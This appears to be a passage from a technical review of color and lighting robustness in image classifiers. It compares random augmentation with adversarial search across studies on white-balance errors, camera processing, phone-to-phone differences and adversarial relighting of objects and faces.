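A search can also adjust the weights of a second network that redraws the image. DeepAugment makes varied training pictures by passing photographs through image-to-image networks with randomly altered weights. AdversarialAugment, by Calian and colleagues, instead optimizes those weights to make the pictures harder to classify. Wang and colleagues call its results on corruptions promising. Its gain over DeepAugment would measure what the search adds.

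Gokhale, Anirudh and colleagues (2021), in *Attribute-Guided Adversarial Training for Robustness to Natural Perturbations*, let the user name the properties that may change, such as an object's size or an image's rotation. They state the goal as training on the worst allowed values of these properties. The step they actually run is different, because it minimizes

$$\ell_{\text{cls}}-\beta\,\ell_{\text{const}},$$

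where $\ell_{\text{cls}}$ is the classification loss on the new image and $\ell_{\text{const}}$ grows with its distance from the original. It therefore looks for unusual images that the network still classifies correctly. That helps keep the labels valid, but it isn't a worst-case search.

The experiments by Gokhale and colleagues also provide little evidence about color. In one, the network has to name an object's color, so the method can't change color. In another, the method varied only noise and blur. Average accuracy at the highest corruption strength in CIFAR-10-C rose from 66.4% to 72.3%, but accuracy on the group that includes brightness and contrast stayed at 71.6%. They did not compare their method with random draws of the same noise and blur, so it is unclear whether the search caused the gain.

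### Random color maps without a search

Modas, Rade and colleagues (2021), in *PRIME*, made the random family wider and left out the search. PRIME combines random filters, which mix neighboring pixels, with random warps and random color maps, and blends the results with the original image. The color map for each channel is

$$\gamma(x)=x+\sum_n\beta_n\sin(\pi n x),$$

with each $\beta_n$ drawn from a bell curve. The sines are zero at 0 and 1, so black and white never change, as with ACE's curves. Unlike those curves, this one can fall as well as rise. With a single term, $n=2$ and $\beta_2=0.1$, a value of 0.25 becomes 0.35 and 0.75 becomes 0.65.

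Modas and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100 with different parts of PRIME and tested it on the ImageNet-C corruptions.

| Random changes in training | Clean | All corruptions | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.0% | 49.7% | 27.3% | 48.6% | 54.8% | 62.6% |
| Color maps | 86.9% | 59.9% | 67.4% | 52.6% | 54.4% | 67.1% |
| Filters | 87.3% | 64.1% | 60.7% | 55.4% | 66.6% | 72.9% |
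| All three | 87.1% | 68.8% | 78.8% | 58.3% | 66.0% | 74.8% |

The color maps raised accuracy on noise by 40 points but didn't change accuracy on weather corruptions, which include fog. Modas and colleagues link their gain on digital corruptions to pixelation and JPEG errors. Random color training therefore improved the benchmark average mostly for reasons that have little to do with color.

The formula suggests why. On ImageNet, $n$ can be as high as 500. Near $n=250$, the curve rises and falls about once every two of the 256 stored levels, so tones that look identical move in opposite directions and a clear sky turns grainy. Filters, however, can change overall brightness. A filter whose weights add up to 1.3 brightens every flat area by 30%. Modas and colleagues found that blending filtered images with the originals imitates the brightness and contrast corruptions.

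Researchers can also prepare random changes before training, because these don't depend on the model, whereas a search has to start again whenever the model changes. With one stored PRIME copy of each image, the network already averaged 65% on the corruptions, compared with 67.2% for four copies and 68.8% for fresh draws throughout training.

Random augmentation can also lower clean accuracy. When Modas and colleagues made the random changes stronger, corruption accuracy rose to a peak while clean accuracy fell, and past the peak both declined slightly. Some of the loss in clean accuracy from adversarial training may therefore be due to the strength of the changes rather than the search for the worst one.

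### Do random natural changes beat adversarial training?

Two studies make a much broader claim for random changes. *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness* (Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders, 2020) used five datasets, including birds, cars and CIFAR-10, and *Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Gulshad and Smeulders, 2021) added a sixth. Both studies trained networks on random versions of one natural change at a time: elastic distortion, occlusion, noise, a wave-like warp, blur or reduced saturation. The saturation change blends a photograph with its black-and-white version, so it only fades colors.

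Both studies conclude that training on natural changes prepares a network for unfamiliar changes better than adversarial training does, but the comparison is much less fair than it looks. To make the changes comparable, the researchers set the strength of each one, including the pixel-norm attack, so that it lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by about 10 points. An attack can do that with very small pixel changes. On CIFAR-10, its mean squared change was 0.02, compared with 269.71 for saturation. Assuming the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, the square roots of these figures show that the attack changed a typical stored value by 0.14 levels, while the saturation change altered it by 16. The usual limit for a pixel-norm attack is 8 levels.

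These experiments therefore compare large random changes with tiny ones found by search. They give little reason to reject adversarial training at its usual strength, or a search over saturation itself, which neither study tried. Because the attack was so weak, it is unsurprising that networks trained on natural changes withstood it.

The findings about random training alone are more useful. Random training mostly preserved clean accuracy and raised it on CIFAR-10 from 93.2% to as much as 95.0%. Gulshad and Smeulders also trained one CIFAR-10 network on elastic distortion, occlusion, noise and fading together. The accuracy lost to fading fell from 10.4 points to 0.2. The network also lost less accuracy on two changes that were not in training, with the loss falling from 10.2 points to 5.1 for the wave and from 10.5 to 3.6 for blur. But Gulshad and colleagues report that training on fading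 alone did not improve accuracy much on other changes.

### When does the search pay?

On fixed corruptions, drawing random changes from a wider family can help about as much as searching a narrower family for the worst change. Wang and colleagues compared their method with AugMix on ResNet-18 networks, as did Modas and colleagues, but the two groups used different training schedules.

| Method | Gain over AugMix, CIFAR-10-C | Gain over AugMix, CIFAR-100-C | Training time relative to AugMix |
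| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AugMax (search and new layer) | 0.9 | 3.1 | 1.45 |
| PRIME (wider random family) | 1.2 | 3.3 | 1.06 |

The times come from ImageNet for AugMax and ImageNet-100 for PRIME. On CIFAR-10, PRIME's clean accuracy was 1 point lower than AugMix's, while AugMax matched AugMix.

Searching helps more when the test also involves a search. Wang and colleagues tested a larger network on CIFAR-10 after choosing the worst of ten random spatial changes for each image. AugMax with its new layer scored 63.2% and AugMix scored 54.3%, a gap of 8.9 points. On the fixed corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, the gap between the same two networks was 3.0 points.

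For color, this suggests choosing the family of changes before considering the search, as with the white-balance casts that Afifi and Brown imitated at random. Random draws easily cover a single hue angle or brightness setting, so a search probably adds little unless an attacker can pick the setting. ReColorAdv's maps have thousands of settings, and random draws would almost never find the harmful combinations. But a lamp or camera would rarely produce those combinations either, so training on them may help little with ordinary photographs.

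## Does color robustness help when a camera gets the white balance wrong?

White-balance errors lower the accuracy of ordinary classifiers, and training on random color changes recovers much of the loss. Afifi and Brown (2019) measured both effects in *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, using photographs processed from real camera files. No one seems to have published the same test on a network trained with adversarial color changes, so the evidence on whether such training helps here is indirect.

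### How the error arises

A camera sets its white-balance gains either by estimating the color of the light from the picture or by using a preset the photographer picked, such as "daylight" or "tungsten". If the estimate or preset is wrong, the whole photograph takes on a color cast. A daylight scene shot with the tungsten preset turns blue, because the preset boosts blue to make up for how little of it tungsten lamps give off.

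Automatic white-balance estimates are usually close but sometimes far off. *Time-Aware Auto White Balance in Mobile Photography* (2025) compares many estimation methods for phone cameras, including a large neural network and the old gray-world method, which assumes that a scene's average color is gray. For these two, the average error on the worst quarter of photographs is about 2.5 to 3 times the median error. Dim scenes are a particular problem because poor light metering often biases the white-balance gains, according to *Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling* (2025). Some color casts are deliberate. *Deep White-Balance Editing* (2020) notes that people don't always prefer colors that look as if they were lit by pure white light.

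### Why later processing makes it hard to undo

Cameras apply white balance gains early in processing, so dividing each channel of the final image by the wrong gain and multiplying by the right one doesn't properly remove a color cast. According to Afifi and Brown, a typical camera then converts the colors to a standard space, adjusts hue and saturation with a lookup table, corrects the exposure, applies the manufacturer's color style, squeezes or clips colors that the file format can't store, and applies a tone curve. Several of these steps are nonlinear, and some cameras vary the tone curve across the picture.

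A tone curve alone can prevent a single blue gain from correcting a white balance error in the finished photograph. Suppose the blue gain is 20% too low and the tone curve is S-shaped, $T(p)=3p^2-2p^3$. A dark pixel whose blue value should be 0.25 after white balance gets 0.20, so the camera stores 0.104 instead of 0.156. A bright pixel whose blue value should be 0.75 gets 0.60, so the camera stores 0.648 instead of 0.844. Correcting the stored values takes a factor of 1.50 for the dark pixel and 1.30 for the bright one. If the tone curve were a pure power of 1/2.2, both pixels would need the same factor, about 1.11.

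Someone who knew every step of the camera's processing could reverse most of them, correct the white balance gains and process the picture again, but could not recover information lost to clipping. Reversing the steps also requires calibration for the particular camera or extra data in the file, which photographs from the web rarely include.

### A gray pixel as a test

A simple way to check whether a color family covers these errors is to see what it can do to a gray pixel. Wrong gains of 1.3 for red, 1 for green and 0.7 for blue turn stored values of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) into (0.65, 0.5, 0.35), a dull orange-brown. Applying the gains to stored values ignores the processing that follows white balance, but a family that can't produce even this simplified shift can't reproduce the real error.

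The table shows how the same gains change white, the orange pixel (stored values 0.80, 0.40 and 0.20) and a sky blue. It also compares several attempts to imitate the cast.

| Change | Gray | White | Orange | Sky blue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.80, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.60, 0.80 |
| White-balance error | 0.65, 0.50, 0.35 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.70 | 1.00, 0.40, 0.14 | 0.26, 0.60, 0.56 |
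| Rotate hue by 30° | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.80, 0.70, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.80 |
| Rotate hue by 30° and add 0.46 to saturation | 0.50, 0.38, 0.27 | 1.00, 0.77, 0.54 | 0.80, 0.67, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.13, 0.80 |
| Channel curves fitted to the gray | 0.65, 0.50, 0.35 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.86, 0.40, 0.14 | 0.26, 0.60, 0.74 |
| Add 0.15 to red, subtract 0.15 from blue | 0.65, 0.50, 0.35 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.85 | 0.95, 0.40, 0.05 | 0.35, 0.60, 0.65 |

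Hue rotation and saturation scaling, which Hsiung and colleagues' attack uses, can't tint a gray, so they fail the test.

Hosseini and Poovendran's attack adds to the saturation, so it can tint a gray. A hue shift of 30 degrees and a saturation shift of 0.46 give the gray pixel exactly the tint that the white balance error would, although the result is too dark. But the same shifts turn the orange pixel mustard yellow and the sky deep blue, whereas the error would make the orange redder and the sky teal.

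Separate curves for each channel, as in ACE, can match the gray and come fairly close on the other two colors, but they can't change white. ReColorAdv's smooth color map can reproduce the whole cast, but this would change the gray's red and blue values by 0.15, which exceeds the attack's RGB limit of 0.1. Because the cast changes red and blue by 30%, it stays within that limit only where those values are at most 1/3.

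The last row shows an example of RGB jitter, a common augmentation that adds a random amount to each channel. It matches the gray and is within 0.1 of the correct value for every channel of the orange and blue pixels. Its main error is in the shadows, where it turns black into dark red.

### Imitating the error on finished photographs

Afifi and Brown built a method that adds realistic color casts to existing photographs, because labeling a large new set of badly balanced ones would take a lot of work. They started with 1,797 correctly balanced photographs, each of which already had ten other versions made from the camera's raw data. These versions combined two photographic styles with five color temperatures, from 2,850 kelvins (about the color of a tungsten bulb) to 7,500 (bluish daylight).

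For each version $t$, they looked for a matrix $M$ that turns the correct colors $I$ into the wrong ones $I_t$ as closely as possible:

$$\min_{M}\;\|M\varphi(I)-I_t\|_F,\qquad \varphi=(R,\,G,\,B,\,RG,\,RB,\,GB,\,R^2,\,G^2,\,B^2).$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the summed squared errors. The matrix $M$ has three rows and nine columns, so each new channel value is a weighted sum of the nine terms. The squares let the adjustment differ between dark and bright pixels. In the example with the S-shaped tone curve, $0.64B+0.15B^2$ comes close to the value that the wrong white balance produces for both pixels, which no single factor could do.

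To alter a new photograph, the method finds the 25 stored photographs with the most similar mix of colors, whatever they depict, and recolors the new one with a weighted average of their matrices. A stored photograph at distance $d$ gets a weight proportional to $\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$ with $\sigma=0.25$, so one at distance 0.1 counts about twice as much as one at 0.3. As in a functional threat model, pixels that start with the same color end with the same color, but the matrices come from real processing rather than from a search for errors.

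Afifi and Brown made ten versions of nearly every validation photograph in ImageNet, 491,010 in all, and ran six existing classifiers on them.

| Network | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| AlexNet | −11.2 |
| VGG-16 | −10.4 |
| VGG-19 | −10.2 |
| GoogLeNet | −10.7 |
| ResNet-50 | −11.1 |
| ResNet-101 | −10.9 |

The losses are almost the same for all six networks, although they differ greatly in depth and design. *Impact of Colour Variation on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) likewise found that deeper ResNets were not much more robust to color variation, but a network with better training and augmentation was.

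These are averages over ten versions, and one of the five color temperatures will often be close to the correct one, so the strongest casts must do more harm than the average. For comparison, *Adversarial Color Film* (2022) tinted 50,000 ImageNet photographs with each of 27 colors. The worst, magenta, lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 36.6 points to 49.3%. A camera would seldom produce that magenta tint, because errors in color temperature mostly push a photograph toward blue or orange.

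### The test on real camera files

Afifi and Brown then collected 518 raw files showing the kinds of object in CIFAR-10, such as cats and trucks. They processed them with Adobe Camera Raw, software that closely imitates a camera's own processing, at different color temperatures and in two styles. This gave 15,098 test pictures with real white-balance settings. They made a second set with the software's automatic white balance and removed any picture that still had a visible color cast.

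They tested AlexNet, which they fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 after it had been pretrained on ImageNet, and SmallNet, a much smaller network trained only on CIFAR-10. The last column for each network shows its accuracy after a program tried to correct the white balance of the test pictures.

| Training images | AlexNet: automatic | Other settings | Corrected | SmallNet: automatic | Other settings | Corrected |
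| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 79.2% | 73.4% | 77.2% | 46.7% | 40.4% | 46.1% |
| White balance corrected | 78.4% | 75.7% | 78.4% | 49.6% | 47.1% | 49.2% |
| With HSV jitter | 79.0% | 77.1% | 77.9% | 47.7% | 46.2% | 48.1% |
| With RGB jitter | 79.1% | 77.9% | 78.3% | 47.4% | 47.5% | 47.0% |
| With emulated errors | 79.9% | 78.8% | 78.7% | 49.4% | 49.6% | 48.4% |

The ordinary AlexNet loses 5.8 points of accuracy when the white balance changes. Training on emulated white balance errors recovers 5.4 of those points, RGB jitter recovers 4.5, and HSV jitter recovers 3.7. All three methods are random augmentation, not adversarial training.

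Surprisingly, HSV jitter recovers almost two-thirds of AlexNet's loss, even though it can't tint a gray. It shifts hue and multiplies saturation and value, which leaves grays neutral. Training on one family of color changes can therefore prepare a network for a change outside that family, presumably by making the network rely less on exact colors. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* describes an extreme case, in which robot-control models learned to ignore color altogether after training on varied lighting.

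The gray-pixel test still predicts the ranking. For both networks, HSV jitter helps least, RGB jitter helps more and emulated errors help most. But the gaps are small, and the 15,098 pictures come from only 518 files. AlexNet scores 0.9 points higher with emulated errors than with RGB jitter, a difference of about 136 pictures, or roughly the number made from five files.

Afifi and Brown also tested the networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images with emulated color casts. The ordinary AlexNet's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 79.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.8% to 52.6% on CIFAR-100. Training on emulated errors raised accuracy on the altered images to 88.9% and 67.0%, the best of any training they tried. They acknowledge that the same method altered both the training and the test images, which favors their own augmentation. The drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 is also more than twice the drop on the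 real camera files. CIFAR photographs are tiny and show little detail, so a network may depend more on color to classify them.

Random color changes were less helpful when the network had to label every pixel of a scene. On ADE20K, a collection of photographs with labeled regions, emulated white balance errors lowered the pixel accuracy of the SegNet network from 60.3% to 55.7%. Training on such errors raised it to 58.1%, but training with HSV jitter lowered it to 53.6% and with RGB jitter to 53.4%. Both kinds of jitter did slightly increase the overlap between predicted and true regions. Color helps distinguish grass from road or sky from wall, so unrealistic recoloring may remove useful evidence.

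### Correcting the photograph first

Correcting the white balance before classification is an alternative to making the network more robust. It raises the ordinary AlexNet's accuracy from 73.4% to 77.2%, about as much as HSV jitter does, and requires no new training. It also brings SmallNet close to the accuracy it has with automatic white balance.

Correcting the white balance doesn't help networks already trained on emulated errors. It makes no real difference to AlexNet and lowers SmallNet's accuracy from 49.6% to 48.4%. The correction program probably makes mistakes of its own, which matter more once the network can handle the original color cast.

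The method of correction matters too. Afifi and Brown found that simple gains, such as the gray-world method's, gave poor results on finished photographs. They instead used a program that fits nonlinear corrections, much like their emulation method in reverse. Even newer correction networks struggle with strongly colored light. *CHROMA-MILL* (2026) reports that, in tests on dark scenes, three systems built around one such network pushed white objects past neutral under mixtures of colored light but left a deep blue cast under pure blue light. A classifier that receives images from such a system would still need some color robustness.

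### What adversarial training might add

The success of HSV jitter suggests that adversarial training on color changes could also help, even if those changes can't reproduce a camera's color cast. But it would have to lower clean accuracy very little, because the ordinary AlexNet loses only 5.8 points to white balance errors. Generalized adversarial training and ACE training both lowered clean accuracy by more than that on CIFAR-10, but recolor training lowered it by only 1.4 points in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment, which leaves some room for a gain. The comparison is rough because these figures come from different networks and test images. On the real camera files, RGB jitter barely lowered AlexNet's accuracy.

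Searching directly over white-balance gains would pass the gray-pixel test. But there are only three numbers to choose, so the search would probably add little beyond random draws unless someone were picking the camera's settings to cause errors.

Pixel-norm training could make classifiers more sensitive to white-balance errors. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) replaced every pixel of each test image with the image's average color. Adversarially trained networks classified these single-color images better than ordinary networks did and better than chance, so they had learned to use average color as evidence. Adding colored outlines to images also hurt their performance more than it hurt that of ordinary networks, and the effect varied more with the outline's color. A white-balance error changes a photograph's average color, so it would disturb this evidence, though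 the experiment did not include camera errors.

The closest published work searches for the worst camera settings without training a classifier to withstand them. Oala, Aversa and colleagues (2022), in *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images*, wrote a camera's processing as a chain of seven adjustable steps, including white balance and gamma. Because gradients can pass through the whole chain, they could search for settings $\tilde\theta$ that minimize

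$$\lambda\,\|V-\tilde V\|_2^2-L(\tilde V,Y).$$

Here $V$ is the set of normally processed images, $\tilde V$ is the same images under the new settings, and $Y$ is their labels. The first term keeps the two sets of images similar, and the second rewards errors. The search finds one group of settings for all the images, as a badly adjusted camera would apply, unlike an attack that recolors each photograph separately.

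For a network that classifies white blood cells in microscope images, changing the black level (a constant subtracted from every raw reading) or the noise removal did more damage than changing the white balance. This doesn't show that white-balance errors are harmless, because the penalty on $V-\tilde V$ discourages changes that shift many pixels by a large amount, as a color cast does. Everyday photographs may also respond differently from stained cells.

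Oala and colleagues also found that corruption benchmarks can be a poor guide to camera changes. They trained the cell classifier on images from each of 12 versions of the processing, which differed in how they reconstruct color from the sensor, sharpen the image and remove noise. Switching to another version at test time lowered average accuracy from 82% to 80%, while comparable benchmark corruptions lowered it to 55%. None of the three training versions that did best under real processing changes were among the three best under the corruptions.

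An attacker who works through a camera also has to account for its processing. In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) created patterns that fool a classifier after one camera's processing but not after another's, and they succeeded 92% of the time against the chosen camera. An attack on finished pixel values can miss these differences between cameras.

### Two phones, two answers

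Cameras can record the same colors differently even when none of them is obviously wrong. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) mounted five phones in front of a screen in a dark room and photographed the same pictures with each. One network classified all the photographs with similar accuracy for every phone, between 59% and 64%, but for 14 to 17% of the pictures it was right with at least one phone and wrong with another.

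Image processing explains much of this disagreement. When Cidon and colleagues converted the same raw files with two programs, the network was right with one version and wrong with the other 14.1% of the time. Changing the file format produced disagreements on 9.7% of pictures. The phones' processors and operating systems hardly mattered. Some disagreement is noise, since two shots taken seconds apart on the same phone can get different labels.

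The researchers then fine-tuned the network on photographs from a Samsung phone, penalizing it for giving different results on a photograph and an altered copy of it. One version of the penalty compared the network's outputs, and another compared its internal signals. The table shows how often the network was right on only one photograph in a matching Samsung and iPhone pair.

| Altered copies used in training | Comparing outputs | Comparing internal signals |
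| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.62% | 7.22% |
| Random pixel noise | 4.82% | 5.12% |
| Random color changes and JPEG compression | 4.52% | 5.12% |
| Ten iPhone photographs per class | 5.72% | 4.22% |
| Matching iPhone photographs | 6.32% | 3.91% |

Random changes to hue, saturation, brightness and contrast helped, but hardly more than random pixel noise. Real photographs taken with the other phone helped most, and ten per class were nearly as good as a full set. For differences between known cameras, a few real examples may therefore help more than a carefully chosen family of color changes.

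Larger differences appear when the network learns from only one kind of phone. In *HeteroSwitch*, Kim, Ghasemi and colleagues (2024) photographed pictures from 12 ImageNet classes with nine phones made by Samsung, LG and Google. Networks trained on one phone and tested on another lost 1.0% to 50.7% of their accuracy, and 19.4% on average. These appear to be relative losses, not percentage points. The smallest loss was between two Google phones with similar hardware and software.

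Kim and colleagues also processed raw files themselves and left out one step at a time during testing. Omitting white balance did the most damage, lowering accuracy by 56.0%, and omitting the tone curve lowered it by 49.2%. This led them to train on random changes of both kinds. They multiplied each channel by its own random gain and then raised the image to a random power:

$$(R,G,B)\to(r_1R,\;r_2G,\;r_3B),\qquad I\to I^{\gamma}.$$

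They sampled the gains and $\gamma$ uniformly from a range around 1. A range from 0.7 to 1.3 barely includes the color cast in the gray-pixel test.

This augmentation raised accuracy on the worst phone left out of training from 61.2% to 63.8% and average accuracy across phones from 64.0% to 66.8%. It also made accuracy much more even from phone to phone. Adding weight averaging, and applying both techniques only where they seemed necessary, raised accuracy on the worst phone to 64.7%. On a larger collection of users' photographs from more than a thousand types of device, the full method raised average precision only from 47.7% to 47.8%. Random gains pass the gray-pixel test, but they make up for only a small part of the differences between phones.

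Recoloring a finished picture also can't restore detail that the sensor didn't record. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) changed a camera's sensor settings and found that digitally imitating different lighting and exposure did not help vision-language models adapt.

### Would raw data avoid the problem?

A network that reads raw sensor data doesn't depend on the camera's white balance, but it is still affected by the sensor's own colors. In Kim and colleagues' tests, switching phones hurt more with raw data than with finished photographs, with average losses between 32% and 56% depending on the phone. Ordinary processing evidently removes some differences between sensors and adds others. Cidon and colleagues did better by converting raw files from two phones with the same program, which reduced disagreement by 11.5% relative to the phones' own JPEG files.

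How much image processing a network needs probably depends on its training. *Spatial-Frequency Aware for Object Detection in RAW Image* (2025) summarizes an earlier study by Buckler and colleagues, which found that the only steps critical for classification were reconstructing full color from the sensor's grid and applying gamma, not white balance. Kim and colleagues' large loss without white balance need not contradict this, because their network was trained on balanced images and then tested on unbalanced ones.

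Other researchers tune the processing for the network rather than for human viewers. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) compares ordinary processing with RAW-Adapter, an earlier system that learns its processing together with an object detector. RAW-Adapter raised the detection score only from 88.3 to 88.7 on a standard set of raw photographs, but from 58.4 to 62.1 on a set of low-light photographs. Learned processing seems most useful in dim scenes, where cameras are also more likely to get the white balance wrong.

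## Does training against adversarial lighting and shadows prepare a model for real light?

The best direct evidence is a test on 500 photographs of oranges in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (2018). Liu, Tao and colleagues added computer-generated oranges to a network's training data, with lighting that was either random or chosen by a search for the worst case. Training with the worst-case lighting helped the network recognize real oranges under unusual light more often than training with random lighting did. This result is encouraging but very narrow. Most other work either finds lighting that causes errors without training a network to withstand it, or tests the trained network only on simulated changes.

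### Shading one surface

A white-balance error changes every pixel of the same color in the same way. A lamp doesn't, because the light a surface receives depends on which way it faces. Liu and colleagues model this with a renderer, a program that computes an image from a 3D shape and a description of the light. For a matte surface, which reflects light equally in all directions, the brightness at a point is

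$$R=\rho\int u(\omega)\,\max(\omega\cdot n,\,0)\,d\omega.$$

Here $u(\omega)$ is the strength of the light arriving from direction $\omega$, $n$ is the direction the surface faces, and $\rho$ is the share of light it reflects. The maximum removes light that comes from behind the surface.

Searching over $u$ directly would take a separate number for every direction. Spherical harmonics are a set of fixed patterns $Y_{l,m}$ on a sphere, running from uniform ($l=0$) to finer and finer detail, and a weighted sum of them can describe any distant lighting. With weights $U_{l,m}$, the integral becomes

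$$R=\rho\sum_{l}A_l\sum_{m=-l}^{l}U_{l,m}\,Y_{l,m}(n),\qquad A_0=\pi,\;A_1=\tfrac{2\pi}{3},\;A_2=\tfrac{\pi}{4}.$$

The factors $A_l$ shrink because a matte surface averages the light from half the sphere, so fine detail in the lighting hardly affects its brightness. The first nine patterns are enough to get the brightness right to within about 1%.

Suppose the light is strongest from above, with strength $0.5+0.3\cos\theta$ at an angle $\theta$ from straight up. A surface tilted by $\alpha$ from facing upward then has brightness $\pi\rho\,(0.5+0.2\cos\alpha)$, and the factor of $\pi$ can be included in the camera's exposure. The table shows the results for a gray ball with $\rho=0.5$, before and after the lamp moves to the left. The stored values assume a tone curve exponent of 1/2.2.

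| Point on the ball | Light from above | Stored value | Light from the left | Stored value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Left side | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Right side | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Bottom | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.53 |

The left and right sides start with the same color and end up with different ones. No hue shift, channel curve or ReColorAdv map can produce that difference. A pixel-norm attack could, but it would need a limit of about 28/255, even for the fairly soft lamp in this example.

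The lighting model leaves out shiny surfaces, light that bounces between objects, and the shadows that one object casts on another. It also allows negative light, which is physically impossible. For example, if the directional part were 0.6 instead of 0.3, the light from directly below would have a strength of −0.1.

### Training on badly lit oranges

Liu and colleagues describe the light with 49 patterns for each of the three color channels, so it can have different colors from different directions. Their renderer can compute how each pixel responds to the strength of each pattern in each channel, which makes 147 numbers in total. The search combines this with the classifier's own gradients to change the light until the classifier fails, usually in fewer than ten steps.

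Lighting chosen to fool a ResNet also fooled AlexNet 81.2% of the time and DenseNet 43.5% of the time. Lighting chosen using five camera views of an object fooled the classifier in 64.2% of new views. The researchers also limited the search to a model of daylight with three parameters, two for the sun's direction and one for haze. They still found harmful lighting, but less easily.

The training experiment added 100 rendered images of oranges to CIFAR-100, where they made up a tiny fraction of the training set. One version gave the oranges random lighting, chosen anew in each pass through the data. The other searched for lighting that fooled the network at that point in training, taking up to 30 steps per image. The test photographs showed real oranges in a laboratory, lit by a projector that cast different patterns of light from a fixed range of directions.

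| Training images | Accuracy on real oranges |
| --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-100 + 100 oranges under random lighting | 40.4% |
| CIFAR-100 + 100 oranges under searched lighting | 65.8% |

These are averages over five networks for each kind of training. All the networks scored about 77% on the ordinary CIFAR-100 test set, so the gain came with no noticeable loss of clean accuracy. The search also took little compute, because it covered only 100 images per pass.

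Most of the improvement over 4.6% may have little to do with light, because the extra images also showed larger, cleaner oranges on plain backgrounds, much like the laboratory photographs. The experiment didn't include a network trained on oranges rendered under ordinary light, which would have shown how much that similarity helped.

The 25-point gap between searched and random lighting is better evidence, because both networks saw the same number of rendered oranges. But the lighting changes also differed in strength. Random lighting moved each coefficient by at most 0.5, while the search continued until the network failed or the steps ran out. Liu and colleagues note that small changes fooled the network early in training, but only dramatic ones did later. The search therefore made the lighting harder as the network improved, and random lighting that also grew stronger over time might have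 closed some of the gap.

The correct answer in the test was also always "orange", so a network biased toward that label would score well, although the steady CIFAR-100 accuracy makes a large bias unlikely. The experiment doesn't show whether the network became better at recognizing apples or cars under the same projector.

### Learning the changes from photographs

A renderer needs a 3D model of every object. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, instead learned lighting changes from a collection of photographs that shows 1,000 real scenes under 25 lightings each. They trained a generator $g$ that takes a photograph $x$ and a short list of numbers $z$ and returns the same scene under different light. The threat model is everything the generator can produce from a limited range of $z$:

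$$\mathcal{S}(x)=\{g(z,x):\|z\|\le\epsilon\}.$$

Because the examples are real, this set can include cast shadows and reflections that the spherical-harmonics model leaves out, if the generator learned them well enough. Wong and Kolter check this by finding the $z$ that best reproduces a real photograph of the scene under another light, which left an error of 0.006. If that is a mean squared error on pixel values from 0 to 1, a typical pixel is off by about 0.08, or 20/255. The learned set therefore contains only rough versions of the real changes.

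They then trained networks to label the regions of a scene, using the most damaging lighting in the learned set. They report that the learned set can make such networks robust to adversarial lighting, both under attack and with certification. But the generator produces that adversarial lighting, so the result is like one from testing a network on the color family it trained on. It is more relevant to real light only to the extent that the generator imitates it well.

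Learned changes may carry over between collections of photographs. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, learned a model of brightness changes on one set of traffic signs and used it in training to improve accuracy on another set.

### Relighting faces

Face recognition is a natural place to look for lighting failures, because faces are curved and systems have to compare photographs taken in different places. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Relighting Against Face Recognition*, searched over the first nine spherical-harmonics coefficients to make a person hard to recognize. They estimate the shape of the face and its current lighting $L$, then multiply each pixel by the ratio of new shading to old:

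$$\hat I=\frac{f(N,\hat L)}{f(N,L)}\,I.$$

$N$ holds the direction each part of the face points, and $f$ is the shading formula. If the estimated shading on one cheek falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the method halves the pixel values there. The face's reflectance cancels out, so the method doesn't have to estimate it.

The table shows how well FaceNet, a face-recognition network, told people apart on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The score is the probability that the network rates two photographs of the same person as more similar than two photographs of different people. Guessing would give 0.5.

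| Limit on each coefficient | Random relighting | Searched relighting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No relighting | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| 0.1 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| 0.2 | 0.995 | 0.984 |
| 0.4 | 0.993 | 0.895 |
| 0.8 | 0.951 | 0.725 |

Random lighting changes barely affect the score up to a limit of 0.4, but changes found by adversarial search clearly lower it. This is partly because the search can push all nine coefficients to their limits, while a random draw moves each one by half the limit on average. Comparing searched lighting at 0.4 with random lighting at 0.8 is fairer, and the score is still lower with the search, at 0.895 against 0.951. The relighting also lowered automatic measures of image quality, so visual artifacts may account for part of the drop.

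Zhang and colleagues tried to reproduce one of these lightings with a real lamp, for a single volunteer. The similarity between the volunteer's photograph and a reference photograph fell from 0.71 to 0.31 with digital relighting, but only to 0.59 under the real lamp, which is about 30% of the digital drop. Part of this gap is probably because they used one lamp, while the search that chose the lighting was not limited to what one lamp could produce. One person is far too few to give a reliable figure, but the result is a reason to be careful with success rates measured on simulated light.

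They did not train a network to resist the attack. Random relighting had only a small effect, which suggests that such training would help mostly against someone who controls the lighting, and much less with faces photographed in ordinary rooms.

### Shadows on traffic signs

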